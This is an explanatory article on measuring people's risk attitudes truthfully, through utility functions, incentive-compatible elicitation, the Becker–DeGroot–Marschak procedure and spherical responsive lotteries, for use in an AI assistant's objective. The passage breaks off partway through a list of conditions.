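# Eliciting people's risk attitudes truthfully for use in an AI system's objective

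## Risk attitudes, utility curves and truthful reports

A risk attitude is a person's willingness to accept gambles. Two people may agree about the odds, yet one keeps their savings in a low-interest bank account while the other buys shares. Risk attitudes matter for AI systems that act for people, because software that invests, books flights or haggles over a price takes chances with its user's money and time. To build software that takes the chances its user would accept, designers need to measure how much risk that is. One way is to ask the user and build the answer into the system's objective, the quantity that the system tries to maximise. This is a case of value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from their answers or behaviour and uses the result as its objective. The main difficulty is getting truthful answers, which experimental economists faced first because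 they wanted to measure risk attitudes in the laboratory and were unwilling to take people's word for them.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) use an example of two diners in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* to explain why an assistant needs to know its user's attitude to risk. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of getting one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate goes to the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only how much they value each restaurant and their chances of getting a table could not plan the evening correctly for both of them.

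### One gamble, measured

Suppose an AI assistant handles financial offers for a user, Maya. It can accept either £40 for sure or a coin toss that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss pays £50 on average, so an assistant that maximises expected money chooses it.

Now let √x stand for what x pounds are worth to Maya. Then £100 is worth 10 to her, £40 is worth about 6.3, and £0 is worth 0. The toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average. That is less than 6.3, so she prefers the £40, and the assistant has gambled against her wishes.

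The average just computed is the expected utility of the toss, meaning the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rule √x is Maya's utility function. It assigns numbers to outcomes such that she prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

Maya's caution is represented by the curvature of this function, which shows how the utility of an extra pound changes as the amount grows. The first £25 adds 5 to her utility, and the next £75 adds only 5 more. A curve that flattens (a concave curve) means risk aversion, a straight line means indifference to risk, and a curve that steepens (a convex curve) means risk seeking. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells his example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000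 ducats for the ticket can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, because each further ducat is worth less to a person the more he already has.

A person can report their utility curve using two quantities. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the person values as much as the gamble. Maya's certainty equivalent for the coin toss is £25, because √25 = 5, which is the expected utility of the toss. The probability equivalent of a sure outcome is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, that the person values as much as the sure outcome. Maya's probability equivalent for £40 is about 63%, because a 63% chance of £100 has an expected utility of 6.3, which is about √40.

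Economists often compress the curve into a single number by assuming that utility is a power of the amount, x^(1−ρ). The number ρ is the risk aversion coefficient; 0 is risk neutral and higher values are more averse. Maya's √x is the case ρ = 0.5. (The formula serves for ρ below 1, and higher values need a slightly different one.) For the offer in front of the assistant, different values of ρ give these results:

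| ρ | Utility of £x | Certainty equivalent of the toss | Probability equivalent of £40 | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | x² | £71 | 16% | toss |
| 0 | x | £50 | 40% | toss |
| 0.3 | x^0.7 | £37 | 53% | £40 |
| 0.5 | √x | £25 | 63% | £40 |
| 0.8 | x^0.2 | £3 | 83% | £40 |

The preference changes at a ρ of about 0.24, and most people seem to be above that. In 2002 the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave subjects ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, raising the chance of the larger prize each time, and recorded when each subject switched to the riskier one. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that between 56% and 81% of the subjects were risk averse, depending on the condition, and that the estimates of ρ centred on the range from 0.3 to 0.5. At either end of that range, the money-maximising assistant gets Maya's offer wrong. But the prizes in the basic version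 were below $4, and in an earlier study of farmers in India, where some prizes were larger than a month's income, risk aversion rose with the stakes. A ρ measured with small prizes may therefore be too low for larger decisions.

An interviewer does this calculation in reverse, relying entirely on the value Maya reports. If she says the toss is worth £25 to her, the interviewer solves (25/100)^(1−ρ) = ½ and obtains ρ = 0.5.

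### The von Neumann–Morgenstern result

It may seem arbitrary to write down √x as the worth of money to somebody. The justification comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which starts from a person's preferences between lotteries and derives the numbers from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states four conditions on those preferences:

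- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, this stays true when someone mixes both with the same chance of some third thing.

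If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who chooses by expected utility has preferences that meet all four.

The theorem also shows how to find the function. A person choosing a holiday might like Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. An interviewer can offer her a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and vary the odds until she likes it exactly as much as Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. This is the probability equivalent again, and it works for outcomes that have no price.

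Only the shape of the utility function is fixed. Its zero point and unit are conventions, as they are in measuring temperature. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75, and if they are set at 1 and 5, Bangkok is at 4. Both scales rank all lotteries in the same order. In Maya's case, 3√x + 7 works as well as √x. The toss then has an expected utility of 22 and the £40 has a utility of about 26, but the certainty equivalent is still £25.

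A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine which choice has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a walk on a day when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose that getting wet has utility 0, carrying an umbrella 5 and walking dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

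Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, nobody can compare two people's numbers without a further assumption. Two holidaymakers may both place Bangkok at 0.75 even though one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad option. An assistant that serves one user can ignore this problem, but it matters for a system that has to add up several users' utilities.

The theorem applies to preferences that meet its conditions, and real preferences often violate the last one, independence. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 whatever the ticket to a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing in both options, many of the same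 people prefer the option with the $2,500 prizes. Independence implies that this change should not affect their choice, because it is the same in both options. No utility function over dollar amounts yields both preferences.

For such a person, risk attitude and utility curvature are different things. Kate's refusal to try for the better restaurant can be explained in two ways. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern account, her refusal of an even chance shows that the mediocre dinner is worth at least half as much to her as the good one. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to leave her valuations of the dinners unchanged and represent her caution separately. Either account can explain a single choice between two restaurants, but they differ in cases like Allais's, where a ρ estimated from one set of gambles can predict the wrong choice in another.

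### Why asking is not enough

The obvious way to learn Maya's certainty equivalent is to ask her for it. Large surveys ask something even simpler. The German Socio-Economic Panel, for example, has people rate themselves from 0, for avoiding risks, to 10, for enjoying them. *Measuring individual risk preferences*, a review of such methods from IZA World of Labor, reports economists' objection that respondents lose nothing by answering falsely. They may want to impress the interviewer or to think well of themselves. The review compares asking people how altruistic they are with handing them $100 and asking how much they will give away. Vanity matters less for risk than for altruism, but it still has some effect, since men take greater risks when attractive women are watching.

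Economists therefore try to attach consequences to the answers. *Responsive Lotteries* (Feige and Tennenholtz, 2011) points out that carrying out every choice would create a new problem, because what a person has already won can change what she wants next. Laboratories commonly pick one answer at random and carry out only that one. Any procedure should be judged by whether the respondent could do better by lying.

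A procedure is incentive compatible if no report serves the respondent better than the true one, but other reports may serve the respondent just as well. For example, an airline might ask a passenger to score a window, an aisle and a middle seat, then give her the seat with the highest score. She has no reason to lie. But if she likes the window best, scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 get her the same seat as scores of 1, 0.1 and 0, so she has no reason to score the aisle carefully. The airline learns only her favourite seat, not the kind of intermediate score that a risk attitude consists of.

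A procedure is strictly incentive compatible if every false report leaves the respondent worse off. Feige and Tennenholtz call this property "truthful dominant", and they treat two reports as the same if they differ only in zero point and unit. The designer has to make the outcome depend on how strongly the respondent prefers one thing to another, so that any misreport of those strengths leaves her worse off.

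When there are several respondents, what one of them gains by lying can depend on what the others report. Suppose the assistant acts for Maya and a business partner together, averages their certainty equivalents, and takes the toss whenever the average exceeds £40. If the partner reports £45, Maya's true £25 gives an average of £35, and she gets the sure sum she wants. If the partner reports £65, her true report gives an average of £45 and the assistant gambles, whereas a false report of £5 would lower the average to £35 and get her the sure sum. A procedure is strategyproof if it is incentive compatible for every participant, whatever the others report, so this averaging rule is not strategyproof. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard to training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs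 is better. It also defines a looser standard, under which a participant may gain by lying, but never more than a small amount ε.

### Three causes of a false answer

Carelessness and confusion can distort answers even when people gain nothing by lying. In one long-established procedure, the respondent names the lowest price at which she would sell a gamble, and a random draw then determines whether she sells and at what price. Her best choice is to name her true value, but this incentive only helps if she understands it. Many people instead name a high price, as they would when opening a negotiation. If Maya asks £60 for the toss, the interviewer computes a ρ of about −0.36 and takes her for a risk seeker. According to a review in IZA World of Labor, this method routinely makes people look risk seeking and no other method does, which suggests that the procedure is at fault. Such errors can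 bias the estimates in one direction, and averaging over many respondents will not remove that bias. The review also finds little evidence that paid tasks predict real risk-taking better than surveys do, and it considers simple questions the better choice for some populations.

A respondent who understands the procedure well may also lie to steer the interview towards a better payment. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) analyses an experimenter who saves time by offering a slowly rising sum in place of a gamble, stopping when the respondent accepts, and then carrying out one of the choices made so far. If Maya accepts at £25, she gets either the toss or a sum she values equally. If she holds out until £36, she still gets the toss if a refusal is carried out, but the accepted offer now gives her a utility of 6 instead of 5. An experimenter who believes her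 answers would then infer a ρ of 0.32 instead of 0.5. Her incentive to hold out comes from the payment scheme and would disappear if the questions were fixed in advance.

The remaining cause of misreporting is the wish to steer the AI system that will use the answer. Maya might expect the assistant's developer to nudge cautious users towards bolder settings, and so claim to be more cautious than she is. Even if the interview's payments make the procedure strictly incentive compatible for its own prizes, she may still have a reason to lie if her answer will also govern how an assistant manages her pension.

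People adapt their behaviour to what they think an algorithm will infer from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 participants listen to songs on a music player built for the study. The researchers told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Those told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied on listening time. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not, which makes it unlikely that they were just trying to please the experimenters. Nearly half reported adapting their behaviour in this way on the platforms they use, and some ignored songs they liked for fear of getting too many similar ones.

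*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the researchers' university. Participants who believed that their decisions would train an AI system insisted on a fair share more often, even when this cost them money. It is less certain that they meant to shape the system, because the researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool acknowledges in WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. The music experiment is better evidence of deliberate steering, because people there changed their behaviour when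 they expected to benefit personally, whereas the ultimatum game players changed theirs whether or not they could benefit from the training. Neither study included questions about risk.

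## Paying out one answer chosen at random

To draw Maya's utility curve, an interviewer needs many answers from her, and the simplest way to make them matter is to carry out every one. But this changes what she chooses. If she is offered £40 or the coin toss for £100 just once, she takes the £40, but if she is offered the same choice twice, she does best to take the £40 once and the toss once. If √x applies to her total winnings, two sums of £40 are worth √80 to her, about 8.94, while £40 and one toss are worth ½√140 + ½√40, about 9.08. Losing the toss matters less to her when she already has £40. An interviewer who looked only at her second answer would conclude that she prefers the toss to the £40.

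The distortion grows with more questions, because the risks of independent gambles partly cancel out. Ten tosses are worth about 22.0 to Maya and ten sums of £40 are worth 20, so she would rather take the toss every time than never. The interviewer would then infer a ρ below 0.24, although hers is 0.5. An Ohio State University article on the work of two of its economists gives a similar example, in which a person who hates risk may choose a risky stock over a treasury bill in every question because a portfolio of many stocks can be quite safe.

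Paying people for every choice can change what they choose, though not always in the direction we'd expect from Maya's arithmetic. *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation* (Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman, 2024) reports three experiments with more than 3,800 participants in total. In the experiment on risky choices, participants chose more safely when the researchers paid for every choice and both options were gambles. When one option was a sure sum, the payment scheme made no difference.

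The usual remedy is random problem selection, in which the respondent answers all the questions and the interviewer carries out only one answer, drawn at random. Maya collects at most one prize, so her winnings cannot accumulate and her gambles cannot offset one another. The interviewer also pays for only one answer instead of fifty.

### Why a lie cannot help

*Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) gives a short proof with six questions and a die. Suppose Maya prefers option A to option B in all six questions. If she answers truthfully, she gets option A from whichever question the die selects. If she lies on question 3, she gets the same result on five of the six rolls, but if the die lands on three, she gets option B, which she likes less. Lying therefore doesn't improve her result on any roll, and the same reasoning applies to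 lies on several questions.

The proof relies on one assumption about Maya, called monotonicity. She prefers one random payment to another whenever it gives her something at least as good, whichever question is drawn. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, prove that random problem selection is incentive compatible for anyone who satisfies monotonicity, and that it is essentially the only such scheme if nothing else is known about the respondent. Paying for every answer works under a different condition, "no complementarities at the top", which means that a person's favourites from the separate questions together form her favourite bundle. Maya's preferences violate this condition because the £40 is her favourite in each question, but she would rather have £40 and a toss than £40 twice.

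Random problem selection is strictly incentive compatible, provided that the respondent is never indifferent between two options, every question has some chance of selection, and the interviewer fixes the questions in advance.

*Constrained preference elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2021) shows that eliciting less information is not always easier. Suppose an airline wants to know only whether the window is a passenger's favourite seat. It gives her the window if she says yes, and tosses a coin between the aisle and the middle if she says no. A cautious passenger who likes the aisle best, the window next and the middle least may say yes to avoid the middle seat, so her attitude to risk distorts her answer. No reward scheme can give every passenger a strict incentive to answer that question truthfully, but the airline can instead ask which seat is her favourite and give it to her.

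### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure

Random selection can also be used to elicit a number from a respondent. In *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) wanted to measure utility, which they considered almost impossible to do directly. In the procedure named after them, a respondent states the lowest price at which she would sell a gamble, and an offer is then drawn at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she receives the full offer, and otherwise she plays the gamble. Her price determines which offers she accepts but not how much she gets for the gamble, so she gains nothing by asking for more than her true minimum.

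The same procedure can elicit a probability equivalent, which is more convenient mathematically and also works for outcomes that have no price. Set the utility of the best prize at 1 and that of the worst at 0, and let u be the utility of the outcome to be valued. On this scale u is also the outcome's probability equivalent. The procedure then has three steps:

1. The respondent reports a number x between 0 and 1.
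2. A random device draws a number q, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
3. If q is at least x, she gets the best prize with chance q and the worst prize otherwise. If q is below x, she gets the outcome being valued.

Her expected utility has two parts. The number q falls below x with probability x, and she then has the outcome worth u, which contributes xu. With probability 1 − x, q lands at or above x. Her chance of the best prize is then (1 + x)/2 on average, and multiplying the two gives (1 − x²)/2. Altogether:

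expected utility = xu + (1 − x²)/2

The derivative with respect to x is u − x. Raising the report therefore helps her as long as it is below u and harms her once it is above. The maximum is at x = u, where the expected utility is (1 + u²)/2. Subtracting what she gets from any other report gives the cost of a lie:

loss = (1 + u²)/2 − xu − (1 − x²)/2 = (x − u)²/2

A false report changes the outcome only if q lands between x and u. The probability of that is the distance between x and u, and the average loss when it happens is half that distance. Multiplying the two gives the formula again. Every false report lowers expected utility, so the procedure is strictly incentive compatible for a respondent who maximises expected utility. The expected loss from a false report of a given size is the same for everybody, measured as a share of the difference in utility between the worst and the best prize,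 whereas in the version with selling prices it depends on the shape of the respondent's utility curve, which the interviewer does not yet know.

### How little a false report costs

The procedure's weakness is that the penalty for lying grows with the square of the lie, so small lies are barely penalized. A lie of 0.1 lowers the person's expected utility by 0.1²/2 = 0.005, or 0.5% of the utility range. A lie of 0.2 lowers it by four times as much, which is still only 2%.

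For Maya, with prizes of £100 and nothing, the probability equivalent of £40 is 0.63. If she reports this, the procedure gives her an expected utility of 0.70, equivalent to £49.00 for sure. If she reports 0.73 or 0.53 instead, her expected utility is 0.695, equivalent to £48.30, so misreporting costs her 70p. But the interviewer now computes a ρ of 0.66 or 0.31 instead of 0.5, and a certainty equivalent for the coin toss of £13 or £37 instead of £25. A respondent who hardly notices 70p can therefore shift the estimate a long way, either through carelessness or because she wants a different estimate.

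Random problem selection makes the penalty for lying even smaller. If the interviewer asks twenty such questions and pays for one, a lie on any one of them costs Maya a twentieth as much, or less than 4p. According to Drichoutis and colleagues, the economist Glenn Harrison made this criticism of auction experiments in 1989. He argued that bids that looked far from the theoretical optimum had cost the bidders almost nothing, so economists could not infer the bidders' risk attitudes from them.

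An interviewer can raise the penalty for lying by offering larger prizes or by narrowing the range of the draw. If the interviewer draws q uniformly from an interval of width w that contains both x and u, the loss is (x − u)²/(2w). Drawing from 0.4 to 0.9 instead of 0 to 1 doubles the loss from a small lie, but the interviewer has to be confident that the true value lies in the narrower interval. Healy mentions a gentler variant that draws more often from values where respondents are likely to be nearly indifferent, but he expects it to be harder to explain.

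Weak incentives may not be why people answer wrongly. Drichoutis and colleagues asked participants to name a selling price for a card with a known cash value, so the correct answer was that value. Participants made smaller errors when the card was worth more and when the offers came from a narrower range. Both results fit the formula, although a wider range also leaves more room for mistakes. But the errors were about the same whether the researchers paid for every round, for one round, or only hypothetically. If small penalties had caused the errors, removing the penalties should have made the errors larger. The researchers conclude that the layout of the choice deserves more attention than incentive compatibility.

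That conclusion applies to people with no reason to give a wrong price. A 70p penalty would deter a respondent who wants to mislead an AI system about her risk attitude only if she expected to gain very little by doing so.

### The procedure as a list of choices

Respondents often find the random offer confusing, so Healy recommends explaining the procedure as a list. To find out how much people value a cheeseburger, he asks them to imagine 2,000 questions, each offering a choice between the cheeseburger and an amount of money, which rises from one cent to $20 in one-cent steps. Everyone starts by choosing the cheeseburger and at some point switches to the money, so the respondent only has to say where they would switch. The experimenter fills in the answers from that, draws one question at random and gives the respondent what they chose in it. For Maya's probability equivalent, the list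 would pair £40 with a 1% chance of £100, then a 2% chance, and so on. She would take the £40 up to 63% and the lottery from 64%. The probability in the row that the experimenter draws corresponds to q.

Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002) uses a price list of the same kind, with ten rows and gambles on both sides. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount is the same for both options and rises by ten percentage points from row to row. Under the power formula for utility, each row except the last has one value of ρ at which the two options are equally good. People choose A in that row if their ρ is higher than this value and B if it is lower.

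| Row | Chance of the higher amount | Average payment, A | Average payment, B | ρ at which A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
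| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | none |

Someone who cares only about the average payment takes A in the first four rows and switches to B in row 5. Maya takes A in the first six rows and switches in row 7. Her choice of A in row 6 means her ρ is above 0.41, and her choice of B in row 7 means it is below 0.68. The last row checks attention, because anyone who prefers more money to less would take $3.85 for sure over $2.00 for sure.

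A single switching point gives only a range for ρ, which may be too wide for the decision at hand. A person who switches in row 6 has a ρ between 0.15 and 0.41, but the assistant deciding between £40 and the toss needs to know whether ρ is above or below 0.24. More rows between the fifth and the sixth would narrow the range. They would also make each row less likely to count, and the incentives are already small. A risk-neutral respondent who wrongly takes A in row 5 gives up 17.5 cents on average if that row is drawn, which happens one time in ten. The mistake therefore costs her less than two cents on average, and it makes her look risk averse.

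The range also applies only to prizes of the size tested. Under the power formula, multiplying every prize by 20 multiplies every utility by one common factor, so people should still switch in the same row. But when Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 and 90 and paid in cash, their subjects became much more risk averse. A power function with one fixed ρ cannot describe this change, and Holt and Laury fitted a more flexible curve to their data.

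They used a list of choices, which doesn't make the person a buyer or a seller, instead of asking for prices. When asked for prices, the same person can seem risk-seeking as a seller, because she asks a high price, and risk-averse as a buyer, because she offers a low one.

### Karni and Safra's objection

The proof with the die assumes that Maya's preference in question 3 stays the same whatever she might receive if the die selects another question. This assumption is close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. People who choose as in Allais's example violate that condition, so a truthful answer may not be their best one.

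Whether people satisfy monotonicity depends on how they think about chances that come in stages. A person who reduces compound lotteries multiplies the stages out, so she treats a one-in-ten chance of playing a fair coin toss for £100 as a 5% chance of £100. Healy points out that, when the questions are about gambles, anyone who satisfies both monotonicity and reduction must follow expected utility. So a person who reduces compound lotteries but violates independence must also violate monotonicity, and paying out one answer chosen at random is then no longer guaranteed to make her answer truthfully.

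Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved the corresponding result for the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. The procedure reveals certainty equivalents if and only if the respondent's preferences fit expected utility. Their result covers a broad class of theories in which people have consistent rankings and reduce compound lotteries. If a theory in that class violates independence, the respondent's optimal selling prices for some pair of gambles are in the wrong order.

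An invented respondent, Omar, shows how large the error can be in the version with probabilities. He values money at face value but is pessimistic about odds, and treats a chance p of winning as if it were p². He therefore values £49 as much as a 70% chance of £100, because 0.7² = 0.49, and his true probability equivalent is 0.70. For a gamble over nothing, £49 and £100, the matching rule (an instance of what economists call rank-dependent utility) is

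value = £49 × (chance of at least £49)² + £51 × (chance of £100)²

Suppose Omar multiplies out the probabilities for the whole procedure. If he reports 0.70, his true answer, he has a 25.5% chance of £100 and a 95.5% chance of at least £49, which he values at £48.01. If he reports 0.97, he almost always receives the £49, and he values the procedure at £49.00. His best report is therefore about 0.97, because the true one carries a 4.5% chance of getting nothing, and he gives that risk nearly twice its actual weight. The interviewer then concludes that he is far more cautious than he is, even though he understands the procedure and doesn't want to mislead anyone.

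Karni and Safra were trying to explain preference reversal, a pattern psychologists had reported in 1971. Subjects choose between a bet with a good chance of a modest prize and a bet with a small chance of a large prize, and also state a selling price for each. Many choose the first bet but ask a higher price for the second. Collins and James (2015) write that no single set of expected utility preferences can rationalise such answers. But the subjects' underlying preferences could still be consistent if the pricing procedure fails to elicit their true values.

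*Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) reports that Uzi Segal showed the procedure can also fail for people who do not multiply the probabilities of the stages together. Charles Holt, who later helped design the price list, applied the objection to random problem selection itself. A subject who treats the whole experiment as one large lottery may let her answer to one question depend on the others, even if every question is a plain choice between two gambles.

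### The replies

The most direct reply is that people may consider each question as if it were the only one, rather than treating the experiment as one large lottery. Economists call this isolation. If Omar considered each value of q separately, he would choose the lottery whenever q was above 0.70 and the £49 whenever it was below, so his answers would reveal his true probability equivalent. Drichoutis and colleagues cite work by Starmer, Sugden and others showing that random problem selection is incentive compatible under isolation, even for people who violate independence.

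Evidence on isolation is mixed, and much seems to depend on presentation. In a 2018 experiment by Healy and Alexander Brown, subjects answered untruthfully when they saw all the rows of a list on one screen, and truthfully when each row appeared on its own screen in random order. Healy and Brown think a list on one screen looks like a single large decision. The errors did not bias the average estimate in that experiment, and Healy still recommends the list because a hundred separate screens are too many. Freeman and Mayraz (2019) found that people take more risks when a choice is part of a list than when it stands alone. Random payment cannot explain that difference, because it appeared even when subjects knew in advance which choice would count.

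Other replies concern preference reversal. Loomes and colleagues note that reversals also occurred in experiments that did not use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, including some with no payment linked to the answers. In their own experiment, subjects chose between pairs of options and never priced them, and the design ruled out the explanations based on random payment. The choices still formed systematic cycles, matching a pattern in which a person prefers the likely modest prize to the unlikely large one, the unlikely large prize to a sure sum, and the sure sum to the likely modest prize. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* also reports that later experiments contradicted the explanations of Holt and of Karni and Safra.

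These results are good evidence that the procedure is not the main cause of preference reversals, but they do not refute Karni and Safra's theorem. They also give an interviewer little reassurance, because circular choices violate transitivity, and no utility function fits such choices however honestly the subject answers. The experiment with cards of known cash value does not settle the matter either, because only experiments in which people value gambles can test the objection. A seller who names such a card's true value gets either that value or a higher offer, whatever the draw, so she has no reason to misreport even if she violates independence.

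Some economists respond by asking each person a single question and carrying out the answer. This avoids every interaction between questions and suits comparisons between groups of people. It is little use for measuring one person's curve, because a single choice between £40 and the toss would show only that Maya's ρ is above 0.24.

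## Lotteries whose odds depend on the reported utilities

A single question reveals little about Maya if it has only two possible answers. Feige and Tennenholtz propose a single question with infinitely many answers, each leading to a different lottery. They call the procedure a responsive lottery, and it has three steps:

1. The respondent reports a utility for each of n alternatives.
2. A rule that she knows in advance turns these n numbers into n chances that add up to 1.
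3. A draw with those chances picks one alternative, and she receives it.

The method involves no money unless the designer lists sums of money among the alternatives. There is one draw and one prize, so winnings cannot accumulate as they do when an interviewer pays for many answers. Choosing the rule that turns reported utilities into odds is difficult. *A method for eliciting utilities and its application to collective choice* (2006) had already described designing such direct incentives as difficult.

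### Why the favourite reveals only the favourite

The simplest rule gives the person the alternative with the highest reported utility, so it reveals only her favourite, as in the airline seat example. No rule without a random draw can do much better. A passenger can rank three seats in six ways but can receive only three different prizes, so some rankings must lead to the same prize, and she has no reason to distinguish between them in her report. A lottery gives the designer more possible outcomes, since a 33% chance of the aisle seat is a different outcome from a 37% chance.

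If the chance of each prize is proportional to its reported utility, people can gain by lying. Suppose the prizes are nothing, £25 and £100. Maya values £x at √x, so her utilities are 0, 5 and 10, or 0, 0.5 and 1 if the worst prize is set at 0 and the best at 1. If she reports these truthfully, her chances of the three prizes are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and her expected utility is 0.83. If she claims that £25 is worth nothing to her, she gets £100 for certain, a utility of 1. A truthful rule has to offset a higher chance of £100 with something worse for her, such as a higher chance of getting nothing.

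### The spherical rule

Feige and Tennenholtz use geometry to find such a rule. Each lottery over three prizes is a point in a triangle. Each corner gives one prize with certainty, and the centre gives each prize one chance in three. Maya's utilities determine the direction across the triangle in which her expected utility rises fastest. If she could choose any point, she would go as far as possible in that direction and reach the £100 corner. Everyone else who likes £100 best would do the same, so the choice reveals only a person's favourite prize.

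Now suppose she may choose only from the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. Each direction has its own furthest point on the circle, so people with different directions choose different lotteries. The interviewer can infer the direction from the chosen lottery, and the direction determines the utilities except for their zero point and unit. With more than three alternatives, the circle becomes a sphere.

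The spherical rule computes this best point from the respondent's report. For Maya's true utilities, (0, 0.5, 1), the calculation is:

1. Subtract the average, 0.5, from each number. This leaves (−0.5, 0, 0.5).
2. Rescale these numbers so that their length, the square root of the sum of their squares, equals the radius of the circle. The radius is 1/√(n(n−1)), or about 0.408 for three alternatives. The length is 0.707, so the numbers shrink to (−0.289, 0, 0.289).
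3. Add 1/n to each. The chances are (0.045, 0.333, 0.622).

The radius is the distance from the centre of the triangle, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), to the midpoint of a side, such as (0, 1/2, 1/2). A larger circle would include points with negative probabilities.

Maya's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.333 + 0.622 = 0.789. If she overstates the value of £25 and reports (0, 0.8, 1), her chances become (0.006, 0.442, 0.552). She is less likely to get nothing but also less likely to get £100, and her expected utility falls to 0.773.

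A general formula shows how the loss depends on the size of the lie. Let ū be the average of the true utilities, L their length after subtracting that average, r the radius, and θ the angle between the true and the reported directions. Then:

expected utility = ū + rL cos θ

loss from a false report = rL(1 − cos θ)

The term ū is what she would get from the centre of the circle. The rest comes from moving a distance r in the reported direction, which helps her only to the extent that this direction agrees with the true one. The cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide and falls as the angle between them grows to 180°, so a larger angle always means a larger loss. For Maya, rL is 0.289.

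| Report for £0, £25 and £100 | Angle | Chances of £0, £25 and £100 | Expected utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 1), the truth | 0° | 4.5%, 33.3%, 62.2% | 0.789 | 0 |
| (0, 0.6, 1) | 7° | 2.7%, 37.2%, 60.1% | 0.787 | 0.002 |
| (0, 0.8, 1) | 19° | 0.6%, 44.2%, 55.2% | 0.773 | 0.016 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 30° | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.750 | 0.039 |
| (0, 1, 0.5) | 60° | 4.5%, 62.2%, 33.3% | 0.644 | 0.144 |
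| (1, 0.5, 0) | 180° | 62.2%, 33.3%, 4.5% | 0.211 | 0.577 |

These lotteries heavily penalize reversing the ranking but only weakly penalize small lies. For small angles, the loss grows roughly with the square of the angle, much as it grows with the square of the misreport in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. A misreport of 0.1 loses the respondent about 0.2% of the utility range here, compared with 0.5% in that procedure. The same misreport lowers the lottery's value to Maya from £62.20 to £61.90, but raises the interviewer's estimate of her ρ from 0.5 to 0.63.

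Shapes other than the circle also work. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) prove that a set of lotteries works exactly when it is strictly convex and smooth, meaning that its boundary has no straight stretches or corners. Some respondents would be indifferent between many lotteries on a straight stretch, and respondents with different utilities would choose the same lottery at a corner. An egg shape works, but a rounded rectangle does not because its sides are straight.

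### Algebraic conditions for three alternatives

For three alternatives, the designer can also work with formulas. Let x be the reported utility of the middle alternative, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances of the worst, middle and best. Feige and Tennenholtz prove that a rule is strictly incentive compatible if it meets these conditions:

- The chances are never negative and add up to 1.
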